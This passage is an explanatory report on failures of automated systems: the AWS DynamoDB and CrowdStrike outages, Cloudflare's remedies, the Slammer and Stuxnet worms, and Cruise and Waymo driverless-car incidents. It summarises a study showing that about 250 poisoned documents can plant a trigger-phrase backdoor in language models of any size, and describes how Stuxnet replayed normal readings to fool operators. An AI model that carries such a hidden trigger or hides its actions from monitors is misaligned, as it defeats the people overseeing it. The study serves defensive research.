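A month earlier, automated programs at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage, had interfered with one another. They behaved like two railway clerks who keep the timetable on a noticeboard up to date. One clerk checks that his timetable is newer than the one on the board, but is delayed before he can pin it up. Meanwhile, his colleague pins up a still newer one and starts throwing out old timetables. The first clerk then arrives and replaces hers with his, and she takes his down because it is old, leaving the board empty.

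AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a failure in the automated management of the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to look up the numerical address for a name. A program called the DNS Planner writes plans for directing traffic to DynamoDB, a database service on which many others depend, and three identical programs called Enactors apply them. On the night of 19 October, a delayed Enactor replaced a new plan with an old one. It had checked the plan's age at the start, but the result was out of date by the time it applied the plan. A second Enactor then deleted the old plan, which removed every address for DynamoDB in Northern Virginia.

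The deletion also left the records in a state that none of the Enactors could repair, so engineers had to repair them by hand. They finished at 2:25 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the failure began. By then the problem had spread to other systems. Another program had to renew its claim on so many physical servers at once that the claims expired before it could finish. Later, automatic health checks took working machines out of service because their network connections were not ready yet, and engineers switched off part of that safety system to get the machines back. AWS says the disruption ended at 2:20 p.m. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

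### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells a security program that works deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The company regularly sends it files describing new methods of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition for one type of file had 21 fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm for months because the early files accepted anything in the twenty-first field, so the program never tried to read it. On 19 July 2024 a new file required a particular value in that field, and the program read past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

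CrowdStrike's automatic validator, meant to catch bad files, passed this one because it was also built for 21 fields. CrowdStrike says in its preliminary report that it released the file because of tests in March, trust in the validator and the success of earlier files. The crash left more than 8 million Windows computers restarting repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

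### Parts that worked as built

Most of the components in these three cases worked as designed. Cloudflare's database listed every column the account could see. The distribution system delivered the newest file promptly, the memory limit held, and the websites' rules blocked low scores. At AWS, the clean-up deleted an old plan. The harm came from the combination, which is what Perrow meant by interactive complexity.

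The outage involved ordinary programming mistakes. A query failed to name its database, and a program crashed when a list was too long. Cloudflare later wrote that its new coding rules would have led reviewers to reject the code behind its outages. An engineer who looked at the right line could have seen the danger, though perhaps not that it would lead to people being blocked from websites as suspected bots.

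### Validation, staged release and off switches

The first remedy in Cloudflare's November report was to check the files its own machines make as strictly as those that users send in. Programmers expect users' files to contain errors or malicious content, but tend to trust files from their own database. A simple check would have been enough here: count the features, look for duplicates, and compare the new file with the last one. If the new file had failed, the server would have kept using the old one. *Code Orange* acknowledges that the worst result in November would then have been a model without its latest adjustments.

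CrowdStrike's case shows that such a check can fail if the validator contains the same wrong number as the file it validates. CrowdStrike corrected its validator and added a second check to the program on customers' computers, at the point where it reads the list. This second check would prevent a crash even if the validator failed again.

Staged release means sending a change to a few machines first and to the rest only if those keep working. Cloudflare already released new versions of its software this way, first to its own employees, then to some non-paying customers, and then more widely, and its systems automatically restored the old version if errors rose. But it did not stage changes to configuration, the settings and data files that govern how the software behaves, and these reached 90 per cent of its servers within seconds. If the bad file had gone to only 1 per cent of the servers,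 engineers could have taken the same three hours to understand it and most of the public would never have heard about it. CrowdStrike adopted staged release for its files after July 2024 and gave customers some control over when they receive them.

Releasing changes in stages takes time, and a security company often has little. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was hurrying to protect customers from a flaw in React, a widely used programming framework, when a configuration change took down 28 per cent of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. In October 2026, researchers disclosed serious flaws in PHP, the language much of the web is written in. Cloudflare had switched on protection by default about nine hours earlier (Cloudflare, 2026; *Cloudflare détecte des millions de tentatives d'exploitation*). The French report quotes the company's chief executive, Matthew Prince, as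 saying tens of thousands of attempted attacks came within 45 minutes of the announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours.

Cloudflare had nine hours, which left time for an hour of staging. If a company first learned of a flaw from the public announcement, an hour of staging would leave a great many websites unprotected in the meantime. This supports having a faster way to deploy emergency changes, but with strict conditions on its use. Most changes are not emergencies, and *Code Orange* itself says that near-instant deployment is rarely necessary.

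In its November report, Cloudflare also promised more global off switches, which disable a feature across the whole network. Engineers could have used one to turn off bot scoring while they were still arguing about the cause, if the proxy could pass traffic without it. Websites would have temporarily lost their protection against bots. Off switches are also risky, because they must take effect everywhere at once, so engineers cannot apply them in stages. The December outage came from a change to a control flag, the kind of setting an off switch uses, in Cloudflare's global configuration system.

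### What Cloudflare did in 2026

*Code Orange* set the end of March 2026 as the deadline for the main repairs. On 1 May, in a second post also titled *Code Orange*, the company announced that the repairs were finished. Configuration changes now go out in stages "in most cases", through a new system called Snapstone that monitors for errors and reverses a bad change. A server that receives a file it cannot read keeps the last good one. If it has none, it lets traffic through without the feature. Staff have emergency access to 18 key internal services, and more than 200 people practised using it in a drill on 7 April.

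That covers the validation of machine-made files and staged release, the two measures that would have mattered most on 18 November. Cloudflare does not mention the promised off switches in the announcement. The announcement is also the company's own account, with no outside audit.

Later events offer only a weak test. On 3 September 2026, users reported widespread problems, but Cloudflare denied any significant disruption, according to IBTimes Australia's *Cloudflare Down* (2026). On 27 October, Cloudflare (2026) blamed connection failures on other vendors' firewalls and said its own network was working normally. A month later, a fault locked a small number of customers out of the control panel, but websites stayed up and protected, according to Albeu's *Cloudflare rikthen funksionimin e panelit të administrimit përpara Black Friday*. The control panel and the websites had failed together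 in November 2025, so the separation between them may be working.

### Is more automation the answer?

The repair programme caused an outage on 20 February 2026. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, and staff used to remove these by hand when a customer asked. As part of the move to safer changes, engineers replaced this manual step with an automatic clean-up task. According to the company's account (Tuber and Trumic, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, 2026), the task had a bug, and Cloudflare withdrew routes that customers were still using, so the rest of the internet could no longer reach those addresses. Cyber Security News reports that the outage lasted six hours and seven minutes and affected 25 per cent of customer-owned addresses. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) notes the irony that a system meant to improve reliability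 contributed to the incident.

Other cases support the view that each layer of automation adds a new source of failure. AWS ran three Enactors so that the service would survive the loss of one, but the outage happened because there was more than one. CrowdStrike's staff trusted a file partly because a validator had passed it.

The usual reply is that nobody can run networks of this size by hand, and this is true of the routine work. Cloudflare handles billions of requests a day. If a person needed ten seconds to judge each one, every billion would take about 116,000 people working around the clock. AWS maintains hundreds of thousands of DNS records for services such as DynamoDB in each region, and must change them whenever equipment fails. Yet after the outage AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could repair them, so it could evidently manage without them for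 a time, however much extra work that took.

The reply shows that software must judge the requests, but not that one new file should reach every server within seconds. Until February, people removed customers' addresses by hand. Where automation is unavoidable, its owner can still limit how much a single action changes. AWS promised to cap how much capacity one load balancer, which spreads traffic over many machines, can remove when health checks fail. Cloudflare has begun to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, so that a bad change breaks only one copy.

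Like price halts in share markets, such limits work without a diagnosis of the problem, but someone still has to decide what happens when a system reaches them. Cloudflare's newer proxy, for example, crashed when the number of features exceeded its cap of 200.

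## Infected control systems: the Slammer and Stuxnet worms

Knight, Cloudflare and Amazon damaged their own systems by accident. Hostile code can also use a system's authority against its owner, as two worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) did. In January 2003, Slammer spread across the internet in ten minutes and disabled a safety display at an American nuclear plant. Stuxnet, which a Belarusian security firm found in 2010, strained the machinery of an Iranian uranium plant while the staff saw normal readings.

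Both worms were also narrow autonomous systems, although neither used a trained model. A worm can do harm without destructive instructions, as the Morris worm did in 1988 by reinfecting the same machines until its copies used up their capacity.

### Instructions, readings and training data

Suppose a waterworks uses a program to keep a tank between two and four metres full. The program reads a gauge, runs a pump, and consults a trained model that predicts how much water the town will need. An attacker could corrupt it in three ways:

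| What the attacker corrupts | What happens | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The program's instructions | The upper limit becomes six metres, and the tank overflows | Comparing the program with a trusted copy |
| The gauge's readings | The gauge shows three metres at every level, so the pump never stops | A second gauge, or a look in the tank |
| The model's training data | The model expects little demand on Monday mornings, and the town runs short | Checking where the records came from |

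If the gauge gives false readings, comparing the program with a trusted copy won't reveal the problem, because the program is working as its owner intended but with false information. Contaminated training data is even harder to trace, since no single line of the model contains the fault. A float switch that cuts the pump's power at five metres would prevent both overflows, whatever their cause, but it wouldn't prevent the shortage.

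### Slammer: 75,000 machines in ten minutes

Slammer infected computers that ran a Microsoft database program. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but tens of thousands of machines still lacked it. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed the worm's growth partly from traffic to unused internet addresses, where no legitimate messages should arrive. They estimated that in the first minute the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second.

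If growth had continued at that rate, the number infected after *t* seconds would have been

*N* = 2^(*t* / 8.5)

An infection spreads from one machine to 75,000 in about 16 doublings, which takes about 140 seconds. Code Red, a 2001 worm, doubled every 37 minutes and would have needed about ten hours to spread as far.

Slammer took up to ten minutes to infect 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines because its spread slowed as it grew. It picked addresses at random, so more of its probes reached machines it had already infected. Once half the vulnerable machines had the worm, half of the probes that reached a vulnerable machine were wasted. The copies also used up network capacity. After about three minutes they were sending 55 million probes a second, and many connections could carry no more.

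Moore and colleagues counted 74,856 addresses infected by Slammer. This is a minimum, because bugs in the worm's code for picking addresses meant that many copies never probed the parts of the network the researchers were watching.

Slammer carried no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic knocked out other services. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), a later version of the study, mentions cancelled flights, failures in Bank of America's cash machines, and the loss of data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington.

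Many network operators began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but the worm had finished spreading in ten minutes. The blocking therefore relieved the congestion but prevented almost no infections. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against fast worms have to be automatic.

But Slammer was an unusually easy case for an automatic defence. The worm's messages were simple to recognise and used a channel that carried little other important traffic. The researchers point out that if the worm had used the channel for ordinary web pages, blocking that channel could have done more harm than the worm. An automatic blocker would have to decide within seconds, before a person could identify the legitimate traffic.

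### The Davis-Besse nuclear plant

Slammer also got into the network of Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The reactor had been shut down since February 2002, when workers found a hole in its steel lid. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2003) described the incident in a notice to other plants. Computers at the site began to slow down in the morning as the worm's traffic filled the network. At 4:50 p.m. the plant lost its Safety Parameter Display System for 4 hours and 50 minutes. At 5:13 p.m. it lost the plant process computer for 6 hours and 9 minutes.

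The systems that control and protect the reactor kept working. The display had an analogue backup that the worm did not affect, according to OODA Loop (2003), a security news site. An NRC spokesman told CBS News that operators use the two lost systems to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents, but that neither formally counts as safety equipment. Disabling them could not have caused an accident, though it could have made one harder to manage if the reactor had been running.

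Slammer appeared at about 12:30 a.m. Ohio time, more than sixteen hours before the display failed at Davis-Besse, so the worm's speed does not explain the failure. Microsoft issued an alert that day. The company's firewall, which filters traffic from outside, would have stopped the worm, but it came in through a consultant's connection to the company's network that bypassed the firewall. The NRC had warned plants about such connections a year earlier. The company's information technology staff dealt with the warning but did not tell the engineers who looked after the plant's computers, and those engineers had not heard about Microsoft's patch either.

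### Stuxnet: a worm that picked its moment

Iran's plant at Natanz enriches uranium in centrifuges, whose fast-spinning rotors break easily if the gas pressure or speed is wrong. Small industrial computers called controllers run the valves and motors. These controllers had no connection to the internet, so Stuxnet would have had to arrive on a removable drive, perhaps carried by an employee who didn't know it was infected. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) consider this the likely route.

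Nobody could send Stuxnet instructions without a connection, so its makers had to write code for it to recognise its target and decide what to do next. Before it attacked, the worm checked for a particular kind of controller attached to enough motor drives of the right types. The code also listed the motors' normal frequency as 1,064 cycles per second, the same figure an official gave Albright and colleagues' institute in 2008 for Iran's centrifuges. That match is among the best evidence that those centrifuges were the target.

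The control-systems specialist Ralph Langner analyzed both versions of Stuxnet. His *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) explains that the earlier one shut valves to raise the gas pressure. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) reports that this version was apparently active by late 2007. The 2009 version changed the rotors' speed instead. It set them to run a third too fast for fifteen minutes, left them alone for about a month, then set them to slow almost to a stop and speed back up over fifty minutes.

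The earlier version recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them in a loop during the attack, so the control room's screens and alarms showed nothing unusual. The later version, which carried out the speed attack, suspended the controller's normal program, so the controller stopped updating its record of the speed. Any screen that drew on that record would have kept showing the last normal figure, which would have looked right because the speed hardly varies in normal running. Many accounts say the later version also replayed recorded readings, but Langner calls this a misconception.

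Stuxnet corrupted both the plant's instructions and its readings. Managers at Natanz reportedly put the breakages down to human error (Aanonsen, 2025, *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*), whereas the staff at Knight knew within minutes that something was wrong. Langner thinks Stuxnet's makers deliberately limited the damage, because hundreds of centrifuges failing at once would have prompted an investigation, while a higher rate of breakage looks like bad engineering. He adds that experienced staff could have heard the rotors changing speed if they had taken off their ear protection.

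The later version of Stuxnet also copied itself through local networks and on USB sticks. It spread to computers in other countries, although it remained far more common in Iran, and it did not attack machines without the right equipment. Langner argues that the self-copying was added deliberately, perhaps because the makers could no longer get the worm into the plant through people they had access to. He rejects the popular explanation that a programming error let the worm escape. The additions made Stuxnet much easier to recognise as malicious, and its discovery followed.

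### How many centrifuges did it break?

Stuxnet is usually said to have broken about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. That figure comes from Albright and colleagues, who saw in international inspectors' reports that Iran had removed and replaced roughly that many in late 2009 or early 2010, and inferred that they had broken.

Centrifuges at Natanz often broke even without Stuxnet. Officials put the normal failure rate at up to 10 per cent a year, or almost 870 of the 8,692 centrifuges installed at the peak. The loss of 1,000 within a few months was therefore more than normal failures would cause in a year. Either Stuxnet or a badly made batch could explain it, although Albright and colleagues point out that a bad batch should have failed sooner. They could not confirm that the plant used the motor drives that Stuxnet targeted. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose over the same period.

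Aanonsen estimates that Stuxnet destroyed "over a thousand" centrifuges, but the figure comes from Albright and colleagues, so it is hardly independent support. Langner considers the damage unclear because nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers the worm infected. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of its impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and suggests that the 2009 version may even have benefited Iran overall.

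Iran's president said that hostile software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. He had good reason to play down the damage but little reason to invent it, so Stuxnet probably did some damage. A lasting setback is unlikely, because Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. The institute also cites the political scientist Jon Lindsay's view that Stuxnet achieved at best a temporary slowdown.

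### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means slipping harmful examples into the data a model learns from, so the attacker never needs access to the finished system. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would have to control some percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison because they learn from the most text.

A team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained language models of several sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest training set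 was more than forty times the smallest. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular job.

In their main test, the poisoned model produced gibberish when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. This is a narrow effect, a nuisance that is easy to notice. The result does not establish that 250 documents could teach a model to do something complicated and harmful on cue, or that a model trained on pump records would behave like one trained on text.

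The result suggests that adding good data may not offset the bad. If it applied to the waterworks, ten more years of accurate records would not remove the effect of the false ones. Ordinary testing might also miss the problem, because a model with a hidden trigger behaves normally until the trigger appears. The waterworks would do better to control who can write to its records and to limit what the pump can do in response to the model's forecasts.

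### Could a narrow AI virus threaten the whole world?

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger expect future viruses to contain narrow AI. Such a virus might write convincing e-mails to trick people into installing it, search for security holes better than any person, and adapt to many kinds of equipment. They argue that it could cause human extinction or the end of civilisation if the equipment it infects is everywhere, as household robots and self-driving cars may one day be, or if a few machines can do worldwide damage, as nuclear weapons can.

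Slammer and Stuxnet each had only part of what a worldwide attack on industrial plants would require. Slammer reached machines all over the world but could only clog their networks. Stuxnet could damage machinery, but only of one kind, and its makers had studied the plant in great detail. Even so, according to Langner, changing the number of centrifuges per group would have made the valve attack useless, and Iran later made such changes. Power stations, waterworks and chemical plants differ from one another far more than Iran's plant did before and after those changes.

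The claim depends largely on whether AI can supply that local knowledge with little effort for thousands of sites at once. Langner gives the pessimists some support. He thinks Stuxnet's methods are general even though its target was specific, and that an attacker could reuse them without a state's resources. Aanonsen summarises Lennart Maschmeyer's opposing argument that attackers have to trade speed, intensity and control against one another. Slammer, which was fast but crude, and Stuxnet, which was precise but took years, both fit this well. Jason Healey replies that states have so far been unwilling to carry out higher-stakes attacks, and that attacks can hit many systems at once and their effects can add up.

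AI could ease Maschmeyer's trade-off, since attackers would need less preparation if a virus could learn for itself how a plant is run. But the virus would have to learn by watching or by trial and error. Watching takes time, and staff at a chemical plant would notice errors. The first failures would also alert operators at other sites.

Turchin and Denkenberger do not estimate how likely computer viruses are to cause human extinction. They think a virus confined to one field, such as cars or home electronics, would not do so. Extinction would take many viruses at once, or one that could infect almost every computer, and somebody would have to design it for maximum damage. If such viruses appeared gradually, antivirus companies could prepare, and people could switch off the most vulnerable systems.

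The paper's warning about dependence on computers is easier to accept than its warning about extinction. Power generation, transport and food production could once carry on without computers, but they are losing that ability. A virus that disabled the computers behind the electricity supply, as CrowdStrike's faulty file disabled Windows machines, and that resisted removal, could kill a great many people through cold, hunger and lack of medical care. Civilisation would end only if repairs failed nearly everywhere for a long time, and the paper does not make the case that they would.

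### Separate networks, independent devices and manual fallback

The most obvious defence is to keep control systems off other networks, but the separation is never complete, because engineers have to connect laptops to controllers to program them. Davis-Besse and Natanz both relied on some separation. Slammer got into Davis-Besse, in Ohio, through a consultant's line, and Stuxnet probably got into Natanz, in Iran, on a removable drive. Langner thinks that people who responded to Stuxnet by recommending such separation had not understood the worm.

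A send-only link is stricter: it lets a plant report its temperatures to head office but lets nothing back in. American regulations require safety-related systems in nuclear plants to be either isolated or send-only, according to an NRC statement quoted by OODA Loop (2003), which probably helps explain why Slammer got no further than the monitoring computers. After the infection, Davis-Besse put a firewall between the plant's network and the company's and began keeping a list of every outside connection.

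Owners can also limit the harm an infected machine does to others on its network. Moore and colleagues recommend capping the share of traffic that any few machines on a critical network can use. Like a trading limit, such a cap works without anyone first diagnosing the problem, and it might have kept the display at Davis-Besse running.

A second line of defence is a safety device that works independently of the main controller. Natanz had a protection system that cut off failing centrifuges and released excess pressure, but it ran on programmable controllers, which the earlier version of Stuxnet took over. The later version left the protection system alone, and Albright and colleagues note that the system might then have saved some centrifuges by emptying them of gas. A spring-loaded relief valve has no program to corrupt, but it protects only against excess pressure. A plant where excess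 speed is also a danger needs a separate device for that, and operators have to test both devices, because a valve can also stick.

The last resort is for people to take over. At Davis-Besse the operators had their analogue backup, although the NRC says losing the computers burdened them. Manual control takes practice and enough staff, and a company that automated to save on staff may have neither. People also have to know that they need to take over. The operators at Davis-Besse could see that their screen had failed, whereas the screens at Natanz would have kept looking normal. A plant therefore needs at least a few readings that don't pass through the computer, such as a dial on the pipe or the sound of the rotors.

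## Driverless cars: the Cruise crash of 2023 and Waymo's safety record

Driverless taxis offer the best evidence so far on whether giving authority to a narrow system can reduce harm. The police keep records of human drivers' crashes, and American regulators require the taxi companies to report theirs, so researchers can compare the two. Waymo, the largest of these companies, reports about 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have in the same areas. But its cars have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. In October 2023, a car from another company, Cruise, ran over a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road.

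### What the car decides and what remote staff can do

The software in a driverless taxi steers, brakes, picks a lane and decides when to pull out, and no human approves these decisions. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, employs remote staff, and Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports what the company told Congress about them. About 70 are on duty at any time, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. A car contacts them when its software identifies an ambiguous situation. They usually answer within seconds, and the software can reject the answer. They do not monitor the cars for signs of trouble and cannot steer them. A separate American team that handles crashes can move a stopped car out of a traffic lane at 3 km/h, but Waymo said the team had never done so outside training.

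The title of Tangermann's *It Turns Out Waymos Are Being Controlled by Workers in the Philippines* therefore overstates the workers' role. But according to the article, they can suggest a lane or a path, which can strongly affect where the car goes next.

Waymo had about 3,000 cars at the end of 2025, or more than 40 for each person on duty to help them. These people do not approve each driving decision, and they barely supervise the cars, because the software determines when to request their help. This keeps the staff small, but it works only if the software detects that it needs help.

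### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate the crash, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote the technical part of the report. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the safety engineer Philip Koopman used their findings to reconstruct the crash second by second.

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman walked onto the crossing on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Cruise car kept accelerating because its software correctly predicted that she would leave its lane in time. The software also predicted the Nissan's path, which met hers, but did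 not account for the possibility that the Nissan would hit her.

| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| 2.0 before | The Cruise software loses track of her, then detects her only on and off |
| 0.78 before | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| 0.25 before | The software orders the car to brake and steer |
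| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 after | The car stops |
| 1.83 after | It sets off again to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 after | Remote staff in Arizona receive live video and sound |
| 5.8 after | A slipping wheel triggers a second stop |
| 8.8 after | The car comes to rest with a wheel on her leg |

She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

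Cruise's staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a collision. But Exponent found that the car would have missed her if it had braked when she entered its lane, half a second earlier than it did. Exponent also accepted that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without looking.

### Why pulling over was the wrong rule

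A car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash or hold up an ambulance. Cruise's cars had already angered San Francisco officials by blocking roads and getting in the way of emergency crews. After a minor collision, the software therefore moved the car to the side of the road, which engineers call reaching a "minimal risk condition". This is sensible when the only damage is a scraped door.

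The rule depended on how the software classified the collision, and the software classified this one as a side impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists the three errors that Exponent found: the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car hit her, and where the car itself was. She was so close that the car's body hid much of her from its laser sensors. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software did not identify them.

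Exponent found no failure of hardware or software, so the car had misread the situation and then followed a wrong rule. The rule also made too little allowance for the chance that the reading was wrong. Suppose a stopped car with its lights flashing has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious injury while it waits half a minute for advice. If a person is trapped underneath, moving is almost certain to cause one. The car should then move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below about 1 in 10,000. That chance was far higher seconds after the software had detected a pedestrian directly in front of the bumper.

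The car waited one-twentieth of a second. Remote staff connected within five seconds, and by then they could hear the bumps. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests requiring remote confirmation before a car moves after hitting a pedestrian, which would probably have prevented the dragging. The pedestrian's body held the car back, a wheel began to spin, and a general rule about wheel slip stopped the car after 20 feet, when it might have gone on for 100. Like the exchange's five-second pause in the Flash Crash, the rule worked even though the problem had not been diagnosed.

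### The end of Cruise

Cruise told regulators about the crash the next day but not about the dragging. It later said that its staff had played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but had not pointed it out. The law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and did not find enough evidence to establish that anyone had meant to mislead. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report did not cover GM's internal discussions. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

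California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, according to the engineer Dan Luu's outline of the report. Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide and recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after a similar collision. It dismissed many of its leaders and cut 24 per cent of its staff. GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

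### A death with a person at the wheel

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* also suggests keeping a safety driver in the car while the technology is still developing. Uber had one in its test car in March 2018, when the car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators reported in 2019 that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. Uber had also programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second to avoid needless stops, and had turned off the automatic braking that came with the car.

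The safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, was streaming a television programme on her phone. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that monotony wears down a supervising driver's attention, on top of any automation bias. A safety driver is worth having in a test car, but the car must still be able to brake for pedestrians by itself.

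### Waymo's record against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes a comparison with the number of crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
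| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |

The counts follow from Waymo's percentages and differences. The intervals come from a standard calculation on those counts. It treats the human benchmark as exact, so the intervals account for chance variation but not for errors in the benchmark.

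Waymo bases the human figures on police records for the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and counts every crash regardless of fault. For the any-injury row, it also adjusts for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

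Waymo's own staff did this analysis, but journals have reviewed earlier versions and anyone can download the data. The reduction has hardly changed as the cars have driven more miles. An early study covering 7.1 million miles found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

The best outside check comes from the IIHS, although it too relies on Waymo for the mileage. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, almost exactly Waymo's figure. Crashes were 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

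Critics object that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so it cannot calculate their crash rate. The average also includes people driving old cars, which is easier to correct for. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which the insurer Swiss Re led with Waymo's help. The study found that Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models.

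The human benchmark is a weak point in the comparison. Waymo puts its own rate of injury crashes at 0.67 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix, but it puts the human rate at 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Most of the difference between its 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco and its 71 per cent reduction in Phoenix therefore comes from the human figures. An error in the San Francisco benchmark would change the headline result, but only an enormous error would reverse it.

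Some harms do not appear in the crash data. The Verge Today (2026) reports that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and that such delays rarely appear in the federal crash reports. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes between other vehicles that a Waymo car may have helped cause without being touched.

Despite these gaps, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers on the streets where they operate. That evidence does not cover other companies, which do not publish their driverless mileage, or driving in snow, which is rare in Waymo's five cities.

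### Faults that every car shares

Waymo's cars all run the same software, so one fault can appear in several cities in the same week.

Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking buses. On 20 August 2025 the company released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Because of how the two interacted, a car would stop correctly for a school bus with its red lights flashing, calculate that it was in the bus's way, and drive on while children might be crossing. Waymo described the fault in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)). The first known case was on 22 September, and the last of the 3,067 cars received the correction on 17 November, eight weeks later. The fault caused no collisions.

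Austin's school district counted 19 violations, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the known incidents came after it, as Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

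In one of the later incidents, a person made the mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent its remote staff a question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus, though all six should have waited.

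Remote staff can also be too few when many cars need help for the same reason, even if there are enough on an ordinary day. If 70 people each need half a minute per answer, they can handle 140 requests a minute, so at 200 requests a minute the queue grows by 60 every minute. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but the software sometimes requests confirmation from a person. The surge in requests created a backlog, which left cars waiting in streets that were already jammed (Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025)). Waymo suspended the service that evening.

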